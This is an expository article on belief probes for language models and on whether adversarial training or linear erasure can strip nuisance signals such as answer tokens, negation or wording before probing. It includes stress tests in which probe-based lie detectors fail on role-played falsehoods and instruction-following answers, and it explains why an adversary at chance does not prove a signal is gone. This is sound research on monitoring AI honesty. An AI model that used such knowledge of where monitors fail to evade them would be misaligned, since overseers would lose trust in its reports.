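# Can adversarial training erase nuisance signals before a language model's beliefs are probed?

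## What is a belief probe, and what can contaminate it?

A belief probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a sentence to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true. Interest in such probes comes largely from AI safety. Language models sometimes produce falsehoods even when they have the information to avoid them, and a developer who could infer a model's judgement from these numbers would not have to rely on what the model writes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the method to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true.

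A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If most of the true sentences in its training set end in "Yes", a probe that detects only that word will appear to detect truth. An attribute like this is a nuisance signal, and one response is to remove it from the model's internal numbers before training the probe. Adversarial training alters those numbers until a classifier can no longer predict the nuisance signal from them, while linear erasure removes the signal with a single algebraic operation. Whether either method makes a probe more trustworthy depends on what the probe was originally measuring.

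### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. It then updates each vector through a stack of layers, drawing on the tokens that came before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers usually probe the activation at the end of a statement, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

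Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Their probe is linear. If h is an activation and μ the average activation over the training set, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts w, but not the language model, until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) finds a direction even more simply, by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones.

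A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labelling of them, including a random one, so researchers test it on held-out data. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements about cities and tested on another 478; Marks and Tegmark set aside a fifth of each dataset. This guards against memorisation but not against nuisance signals, because statements from the same source share the same quirks. If "Yes" correlates with truth in the training portion, it will also do so in the held-out portion, and only data constructed differently can expose the problem.

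The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the 3 × 2 = 6 possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy would be 3/5 with a cut-off at 0.5, but AUROC needs no cut-off. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Reversing the sign of w in this example would give 1/6. A value far below 0.5 means that the probe found a signal that runs opposite to truth in the test data, and nuisance signals are often detected this way.

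### One question, two answers

To build an ordinary truth probe, a researcher makes two copies of a question such as "Are cats mammals?", completes one with "Yes" and the other with "No", runs both through the model, and records the activation at the final token of each. The researcher labels the "Yes" copy true and the "No" copy false. The two copies form a contrast pair. After doing the same for a few hundred questions, the researcher fits the probe's weights, w. The cat example comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced contrast-consistent search, a way of training probes without truth labels. Other papers format the pairs differently. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), some prompts contain a question, a proposed answer and the line "Is this answer true or false?", and the copies end in "True"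 and "False".

The two copies in a pair share their topic, length and nearly all their wording, so a probe can't use any of these to tell which copy is true. But the copies differ in their answer token, and the researcher takes the activation at that token.

How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. The labels swap for "Is 22+59=237?", where the copy ending in "No" is the true one. A probe that only detects "Yes" therefore gets both copies of the cat question right and both copies of the sum wrong. If "Yes" is the right answer to 80 questions out of 100, this probe reaches 80% accuracy without any information about cats or arithmetic. Balancing the "Yes" and "No" questions lowers its accuracy to 50%. Even then, the activations vary with the answer token, which can bias a probe trained on limited data. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar effect when they took activations over a statement's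 last word instead of its full stop. The main axes of variation sometimes tracked the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### The nuisances that matter

Answer-token identity, meaning which answer symbol the text contains or calls for, is the most direct of these signals. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier work that found truthfulness signals concentrated in the exact answer tokens and transferring poorly to other datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, a probe built from a single pair of answers. Its direction is the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and for "no" in response to "Are you a helpful AI?", so it includes whatever distinguishes those two words. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.549 at distinguishing the model's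 factual answers from falsehoods it produced while role-playing characters such as a flat-earther, and 0.325 when both kinds of answer followed the same role-play prompt. The experiment does not isolate the answer token as the cause of these scores, but a probe built from a single pair cannot separate the token from anything else that differs between the two answers.

The effect of negation has been studied for longer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probe using LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, the probe classified 82.6% of a set of scientific facts correctly from the last layer. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 40.8% from the last layer and 37.3% from two slightly earlier layers. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements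 about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%, which is still poor given that the probe had already seen the positive forms of those sentences.

Marks and Tegmark's data suggest that probes may fail on negated statements because they detect plausible text. Truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still rates "France" the most likely country. A detector of plausible text would therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Layer depth also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain city statements and had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while probes from the middle layers handled both. But depth cannot fully explain the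 failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann also saw it using activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model.

Topic can mislead a probe when the true statements in its training set come disproportionately from one subject. The standard check is to leave a subject out of training and test on it. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, last-layer accuracy under this check ranged from 72% on both animals and companies to 87% on cities, excluding a set on capitals that overlapped heavily with the cities. A probe can also fail to transfer when the topic stays the same. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single statements about cities. It worked on conjunctions of two such statements but did worse on sentences that required counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

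Prompt wording also shifts the probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers, and a control with matching final punctuation gave consistent results. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* includes a variation in which the prompt mentions a Professor Smith who was once instructed to read each question literally. Such a change doesn't alter the facts of the question, so it arguably shouldn't alter a reading of the model's beliefs about them.

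A probe can also track whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with prompts in which the answer that followed the instruction was wrong. For example, the model was told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the candidate answers were a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". Of nine probes based on earlier methods, eight had an AUROC below 0.4, and seven of those were below 0.2, which means they usually ranked the false answers that followed the instruction above the true answers that didn't. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers in reverse on another of the tests, with an AUROC of 0.000.

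*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates several of these signals in a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, say 1, and gives a code, say K for 1 and L for 0. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu records the true bit, the answer the rules prescribe, the letter that encodes the prescribed answer, and the answer the model actually gives. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either.

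Cues also turn up where nobody planted them. TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, and its current version pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, computed six surface features for the answers in all 790 pairs:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
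- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

They gave a logistic regression only these six numbers, and kept both answers of a pair together in every split between training and test data. The classifier did not see the questions, yet it separated correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the negation count alone cut accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by no more than a percentage point. Namjoo and colleagues reasonably caution that when a question rests on a misconception, a negative answer is often the right one. The problem is worse in other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers, the hallucinated ones average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973.

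This classifier uses only text, not activations. But a model's activations carry a good deal of information about the text that produced them, so a probe trained on TruthfulQA answers may be able to use the same cues. A score of 70% on TruthfulQA is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

### Decodable, used, believed

If a probe passes all of these checks, its success could be taken to support three different claims, which discussions of probing often conflate. The first is that truth is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the activations. The second is that the model uses the decoded information to produce its output. The third and strongest is that the model believes what the probe reports. High AUROC on well-chosen data supports only the first claim, and Jayabahu explicitly limits his own results to it.

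Showing that a model uses the direction a probe finds requires intervening on it. Marks and Tegmark showed models a statement, shifted its activations along the probe's direction, and measured how far the model moved from answering "FALSE" to answering "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. So two probes can be equally good at decoding while the model's output depends much more on one direction than on the other. Intervention results can also be ambiguous, because a difference-in-means direction trained on probable versus improbable text with no factual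 content scored 0.70 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the statements they tested.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that collecting more labelled data can establish that a decodable signal is a belief. Training a probe requires statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims in economics. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, being commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these instead would pass the same tests. Adding negations to the data removes one rival explanation, but removing all of them would require sentences that nobody can label with confidence, which are the ones where a probe would be most useful.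 Marks and Tegmark concede that this limitation applies to their own datasets.

A further objection is that a probe's output can be accurate without being what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies entirely on his uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. His forecasts contain only information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle invests on his own bad tips. A probe is in the same position, because it is trained to match the labels using any information in the activations that helps. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say that a pattern in the activations counts as a representation only if it carries information, the system uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four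 requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across negation and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't rule out that language models have beliefs. They reject the argument, made by Emily Bender and colleagues and separately by Murray Shanahan, that a language model cannot be tracking truth because it only predicts sequences of words. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, telling true from false might help a model predict the next word, and whether it does so is "largely an empirical matter". They leave open whether a model's internal states represent the world at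 all.

Later work gives the reply some support. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. This shows one way that learning to predict can produce a truth signal, but not that a given probe on a large model has found that signal.

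### Two ways for removal to fail

Trying to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No" from the activations before fitting a truth probe can fail in two ways. The procedure may defeat the classifier it targets but leave traces that another classifier can detect, so the new probe may rely on the same cue as the old one. The procedure may also remove the truth signal along with the nuisance signal. In the set of 100 questions where "Yes" was right 80 times, true and false completions differ partly because their answer tokens differ, so reducing the difference between the tokens can also reduce the difference between truth and falsehood.

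We can't tell from the probe's score on similar data which of these has happened. If AUROC drops after removal, the probe may have been relying on the answer token, or it may have lost information about truth. AUROC could also hold steady, either because the probe never needed the answer token or because it is still using it.

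## How does adversarial training try to remove a signal?

The standard method was developed for training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. Suppose a developer has book reviews labelled as positive or negative and wants to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. A classifier trained on the book reviews may rely on words that only book reviewers use. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) proposed training a network so that its internal representation is good for judging sentiment but useless for telling which kind of product a review describes. The same method applies to truth probes, with truth in place of sentiment and the answer token in place of product type.

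### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The method trains three parts together. An encoder turns the input into a representation, g. A task head predicts the target label Y from g, in this case whether a statement is true. An adversary predicts the nuisance Z from the same g, in this case whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Each classifier has a log loss: the average, over the examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The combined loss is

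E = L_task − λ · L_adv.

Training adjusts the encoder and the task head to lower E, and the adversary to raise it. Because L_adv has a minus sign, raising E makes the adversary more accurate, while lowering E pushes the encoder towards representations on which the adversary does badly. An objective that one side minimises and the other maximises is a minimax objective. One training step runs as follows:

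1. The encoder computes g for a batch of examples, and both classifiers make their predictions from it.
2. Backpropagation computes how each loss would change with each weight (its gradient).
3. The task head and the adversary each take a small step that lowers their own loss.
4. The encoder takes a small step against the task gradient minus λ times the adversary's gradient.

Ordinary training software would add the two gradients in step 4, which would make "Yes" and "No" texts easier to tell apart. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves g unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. It has no trainable weights, and it lets a single standard update train all three parts.

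The weight λ matters most for features that help both classifiers. Suppose that slightly increasing one encoder parameter lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. The encoder's gradient is then −0.3 + 0.5λ. At λ = 0.4 it is −0.1, so training increases the parameter and strengthens the feature. At λ = 1 it is +0.2, so training weakens the feature even though the task head was using it. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1 because an untrained adversary gives the encoder a noisy signal. Under their formula, λ reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

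Other implementations have the same objective but alternate between two steps. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) describes a version in which the researcher fits the adversary while the representation stays fixed, then updates the encoder and task head while the adversary stays fixed.

### Retraining the model or adding a map

The encoder can be the language model itself. As a baseline in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies, and tried unsuccessfully to remove gender from its activations with gradient reversal. Retraining the model makes sense for building a fair classifier, but it is poorly suited to studying what an existing model believes, because any of the weights may change and the resulting activations belong to a different model. If the task head trains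 on truth labels, its gradients may even create a truth signal that the original model lacked.

The alternative is to freeze the language model, record its activations h, and train only a small map g = m(h) along with the two classifiers. Ganin and colleagues did something similar with Amazon reviews, training a network with one small hidden layer on features that a separate algorithm had computed, 30,000 numbers per review. On nine of twelve pairs of product types, it classified reviews of the new product type more accurately than the same network trained without an adversary. Most gains were small, and the largest was from 76.8% to 80.9%. Probe training already leaves the language model frozen, as in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025).

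A map m on frozen activations h also can't add information about truth. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the data-processing inequality to probing. In the notation used here, the inequality is I(Y; m(h)) ≤ I(Y; h), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. But m can rearrange the information in h so that a linear probe can decode what it couldn't before. If m is a deep network, a linear probe's success on g therefore shows only that m and the probe together can decode truth, so m has to count as part of the probe.

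### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

The theoretical case for the method assumes an adversary that is always as good as possible. Let H(Z) be the entropy of the nuisance, meaning the uncertainty about it before seeing g. In a set of contrast pairs, "Yes" and "No" are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Let H(Z|g) be the average uncertainty that remains after seeing g. If p(Z|g) is the true probability of the answer token given the representation, and q(Z|g) is the adversary's estimate, then

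−log q(Z|g) = −log p(Z|g) + log [p(Z|g) / q(Z|g)].

Averaging both sides over the data gives

L_adv = H(Z|g) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of the adversary's error. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the adversary's estimates equal the true probabilities. So the lowest loss that any adversary can reach is H(Z|g).

If the adversary always reaches that minimum, an encoder trained to raise L_adv is in effect raising H(Z|g). Seeing g cannot increase the average uncertainty about Z, so H(Z|g) cannot exceed H(Z), and it equals H(Z) only when g and Z are independent. No classifier, linear or not, can then predict the answer token from g better than by guessing from the token's overall frequency. A representation that is the same for every text would also satisfy this condition, so the method needs a task head. Xie, Dai and colleagues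 (2017) proved this form of the guarantee for networks of unlimited capacity in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*. They add that the encoder can satisfy both objectives at once when the nuisance is irrelevant to the target, and that otherwise λ sets the trade-off between them.

Real adversaries have a D above zero, and the guarantee then holds in only one direction. Rearranging the equation gives

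I(Z; g) = H(Z) − H(Z|g) ≥ H(Z) − L_adv.

If the adversary's loss on held-out data is below H(Z), the representation g leaks at least the difference. When the loss equals H(Z), this lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because leakage can't be negative. Suppose g takes two values equally often, and 90% of the texts with one value end in "Yes", against 10% of those with the other. Then H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z|g) is 0.47 bits, so g leaks 0.53 bits. An adversary that estimates these percentages as 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.64 bits, which proves a leak of at least 0.36 bits. An adversary that always estimates 50% has a loss of 1 bit, which doesn't reveal any leak, even though g is the same.

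*Deep Concept Removal* treats the adversary's loss as a proxy for mutual information, which is reasonable only if the adversary is close to its best. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) also note that the adversarial method gives no upper bound on leakage, and that some of its errors may come from adversaries that fall short of the minimum. They propose an objective that does provide an upper bound. It compresses g while a decoder reconstructs the input from g and Z together, so encoding Z in g does not help the reconstruction. However, the bound includes the entropy of the input given Z. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but nobody knows its value for natural text, so researchers can minimise the bound but cannot use it to certify that little leakage remains.

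Accuracy is an even weaker guide than log loss, which *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) argues is the sounder measure. For example, suppose 80% of the answers in a dataset are "Yes", and a representation splits the dataset into two halves, with 95% "Yes" in one and 65% in the other. The best guess is "Yes" in both halves, so even a perfect adversary has an accuracy of 80%, the same as a constant guess, although the representation leaks 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

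Full independence is also hard to achieve with activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same full set of last-layer activations. That set therefore determines the answer token exactly. Any map that keeps all texts distinct preserves the whole signal, even if it scrambles the activations thoroughly, so an encoder can reach independence only by discarding information.

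### An adversary at chance, a signal at full strength

An adversary can also fail because the encoder keeps changing while it trains. A game with two numbers shows this. Let Z be +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", with equal numbers of each. The representation is the single number g = a·Z, so the size of a is the strength of the signal. The adversary multiplies g by a weight w, and a positive score counts as a prediction of "Yes". Multiplying the score by Z and averaging gives a·w, which is high when the adversary is confidently right. Training adjusts w to raise a·w and a to lower it. The gradient with respect to a is w, and the gradient with respect to w is a, so with a step size of 0.1 each round of training computes

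new a = a − 0.1·w

new w = w + 0.1·a.

Starting from a = 1 and w = 0, the first round gives a = 1 and w = 0.1, and the second gives a = 0.99 and w = 0.2. The game then continues like this:

| Round | a | w | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Full signal, adversary at chance |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | Adversary predicts well, signal falling |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | Signal almost gone |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | Full signal with its sign reversed, adversary near chance |
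| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | Signal almost gone again |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | Full signal, adversary near chance |

The signal almost disappears at round 16, but w is then large, so the next updates push a past zero. The adversary's weight now has the wrong sign, and it shrinks until it passes zero between rounds 31 and 32. Around then, the adversary's score is close to zero for every text, a probability of about 50%, and a researcher watching its loss would conclude that the signal had gone. But g is about −1.17 for "Yes" and +1.17 for "No", so a classifier with any reasonable negative weight would get every text right. Stopping when the adversary reaches chance therefore means stopping at the worst moments in the cycle.

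If the adversary's score passes through a log loss, this becomes, up to a constant, a game that *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses. GANs (generative adversarial networks) train one network to produce data and another to distinguish it from real data. With infinitely small steps, a² + w² stays constant and the pair (a, w) circles for ever. When both sides update at once, as they do with gradient reversal, the pair spirals outward at any step size, which is why a has grown to 1.37 after one turn. When the two sides updated alternately, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles, and extra adversary steps per encoder step did not make the game converge.

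Adding a penalty on w² to the training removes the cycle. The adversary's weight then decays once the signal is weak, and both numbers spiral in to zero. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind make training converge when it starts near the equilibrium, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extended the result to a newer type of GAN. Not every unpenalised game cycles, either. Mescheder and colleagues cite earlier proofs of convergence for data spread smoothly through the whole space, a condition that images may not meet. So the example doesn't predict what a particular encoder will do, but it does show that an adversary at chance isn't proof that the signal has been removed.

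A better test is to freeze the encoder and keep training the adversary until its loss stops falling, or to train a new classifier from scratch. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) trained a new logistic regression and still recovered considerable information about the attributes that adversarial training had targeted.

### R-LACE: a linear eraser against a linear adversary

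One way to simplify the problem is to hide the nuisance only from certain kinds of classifier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) motivates this with the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans that a reader with limited computing power can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can likewise hold a lot of information in a form too nonlinear for a simple classifier. Ganin and colleagues' guarantee requires the adversary's class of functions to include the task head's. By that standard, a linear adversary is enough if the eventual truth probe is linear.

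Ravfogel and colleagues built R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) on this restriction. It works on fixed vectors, so the language model stays unchanged. The adversary is a linear classifier, and the eraser is an orthogonal projection, which deletes a chosen number of directions and leaves the rest alone. To delete one direction u of length 1, the eraser computes

P h = h − (u · h) u.

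For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The objective has the same minimax form as before. Training chooses the classifier's weights to minimise its loss on the projected activations, and chooses P to maximise that loss. An orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point with no component along the deleted directions, so it changes the activations as little as removing those directions allows.

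For least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution. The best direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the nuisance label. After deleting it, no linear regression can predict the label better than always guessing the average label. If the labels are "Yes" and "No" and the activations are centred, this direction is the average "Yes" activation minus the average "No" activation. Marks and Tegmark used the same construction to find a truth direction. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for regression INLP can delete more directions than necessary.

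Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, has no such formula. Gradient methods also struggle with projections, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore lets the eraser range over all such averages, so it can partially shrink a direction. It then alternates between gradient steps for the classifier and the eraser, and rounds the final result to a true projection. The theory of convex–concave games does not guarantee a solution to this relaxed game, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe it as convex–concave. The eraser maximises the log loss, which would need to be concave in the eraser's matrix but is convex in it, as it is in the classifier's weights.

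In practice, the researchers still saw the objective rotate instead of settling, so they checked the eraser repeatedly. In their experiment on word vectors, they froze the projection after every 1,000 batches, trained the classifier to convergence, and recorded its loss. They then kept the projection with the highest recorded loss, regardless of the moving adversary's loss at the time.

This check is far more informative for a linear adversary than for a deep one. With the projection frozen, fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, so gradient descent can find the lowest loss that any linear classifier could reach on that data. If that loss is no better than that of a constant guess, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on that data. If a deep adversary fails, more training or a larger network might still succeed.

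In the R-LACE experiments, removing a single direction was enough to hide gender from a linear classifier. On frozen BERT activations for the biographies, the classifier predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy before R-LACE and 52.5% afterwards, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 directions for a similar effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. R-LACE's result depends on the two labels being separable enough that deleting one direction removes gender but preserves profession. The same separability can't be assumed when probing for truth.

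The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. After R-LACE removed gender from word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender from them with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the erased vectors only to linear classifiers. LEACE, a later method, also protects only against linear classifiers, but it replaces the adversarial search with a formula.

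## Can a fresh classifier still find the signal after adversarial training?

A fresh classifier, trained to predict the nuisance only after the encoder is frozen, can test whether the signal remains when the adversary performs at chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this test on encoders for short texts in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their fresh classifiers recovered race, gender and age even though the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50%.

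### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

Elazar and Goldberg trained a one-layer LSTM encoder on tweets. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and outputs its final state, in this case a vector of 300 numbers. The two training tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user, after the emojis or mentions had been removed. They tried to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age from the representation. The race labels came from an older corpus and were inferred from the tweeter's location and words, using dialect as a proxy. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), annotators labeled 436 users by hand. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 evaluation tweets, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy on both the task and the attribute.

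Networks trained directly on the attributes reached 83.9% for race, 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age, which gives a rough ceiling. Elazar and Goldberg then trained encoders on the tasks alone, with no adversary, and found that fresh classifiers could already predict the attributes well above chance. Finally, they added an adversary with gradient reversal. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and fluctuated there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. A fresh classifier with the same architecture, the same training tweets and the same evaluation tweets reached 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results:

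| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the race signal from the sentiment encoder, but only 16% of the gender signal and 22% of the age signal from the mention encoders, where signal is measured by how far a fresh classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. The adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% in all four cases, so it didn't reflect these differences.

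The remaining signal was sometimes small. Predictions that are right 56% of the time on a balanced attribute leave at most 0.99 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it, so this result shows a leak of at least 0.01 bits. The true leak may be larger, since a better classifier might be more accurate.

The signal was also present in the tweets used to train the encoder and adversary. Elazar and Goldberg fitted fresh classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. They were checking for overfitting, in which the encoder and adversary would have learned to hide the attribute in the training tweets but not in the evaluation tweets.

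They found a more promising clue in the vocabulary. Tweets that nearly all ten fresh classifiers labelled the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. A rare word may appear too seldom in training for the adversary to help remove its signal. If so, this problem should matter less for answer tokens, because "Yes" and "No" occur in every contrast pair.

### Larger, stronger and multiple adversaries

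Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary: more hidden units (from 300 up to 8,000), a larger λ, and several adversaries with different random starting weights, all sending reversed gradients to the same encoder. Each helped in some cases. With five adversaries, the fresh classifier's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the sentiment encoder and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. For age, raising λ to 5 reduced the classifier's accuracy the most, from 57.3% to 53.2%, but it also reduced task accuracy from 72.5% to 69.0%.

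No setting worked well everywhere. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units reduced gender recovery to 55.6%, but age recovery rose to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. On the sentiment task, every larger adversary left slightly more race information than the original one. Training also became unstable. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never got above 50%, and with ten adversaries, the encoder failed to learn its main task. Combining the methods did not improve the results.

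Periodically resetting the adversary's weights or training it for a while before its gradients reached the encoder did not help either. This is some evidence that the failure was not simply due to a poorly trained adversary. However, an adversary trained in advance can still fall behind once the encoder begins to change, so this remains a plausible cause.

### Does the recovered signal hold on new data?

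A year later, Elazar joined a group that questioned what the original test had measured. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) point out that a fresh classifier will use any correlation that helps, and they distinguish three kinds. Some correlations hold in most contexts, such as the one between the phrase "as a mother" and gender. Others change with context, so the word "bling" may indicate one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The third kind are accidents of a finite dataset and have nothing to do with the attribute. All three can raise a classifier's accuracy if the training and evaluation tweets come from the same collection.

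Barrett and colleagues reran the gender and age experiments with the original code, but set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same fresh classifiers, without refitting them, to tweets from other collections and to other kinds of text:

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, after adversarial training | Gender, no adversary | Gender, after adversarial training |
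|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

On data from outside the original collection, most scores are close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied on patterns specific to the sample, and that these patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new data. They also asked 28 people to guess the gender of authors whose tweets the classifiers had labelled most confidently. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors, so the tweets had few obvious cues.

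Fresh classifiers still beat chance by about 3.5 points for both attributes on new authors from the same collection, so the table supports a narrower conclusion than "no leakage". After adversarial training, the age classifier did better on blogs than on the tweets it was built for, which the general conclusion does not explain. The experiments also leave out race, the attribute with the strongest signal. Elazar and Goldberg had tested race on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and recovery was 59.7%, higher than on the original evaluation set.

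Even without an adversary, the age classifier fell from 67.9% to about 51% on other texts. If a signal doesn't transfer anyway, a transfer test can't show whether adversarial training removed it. Barrett and colleagues accept this and say their results don't show whether adversarial training is a good or a poor way to remove bias.

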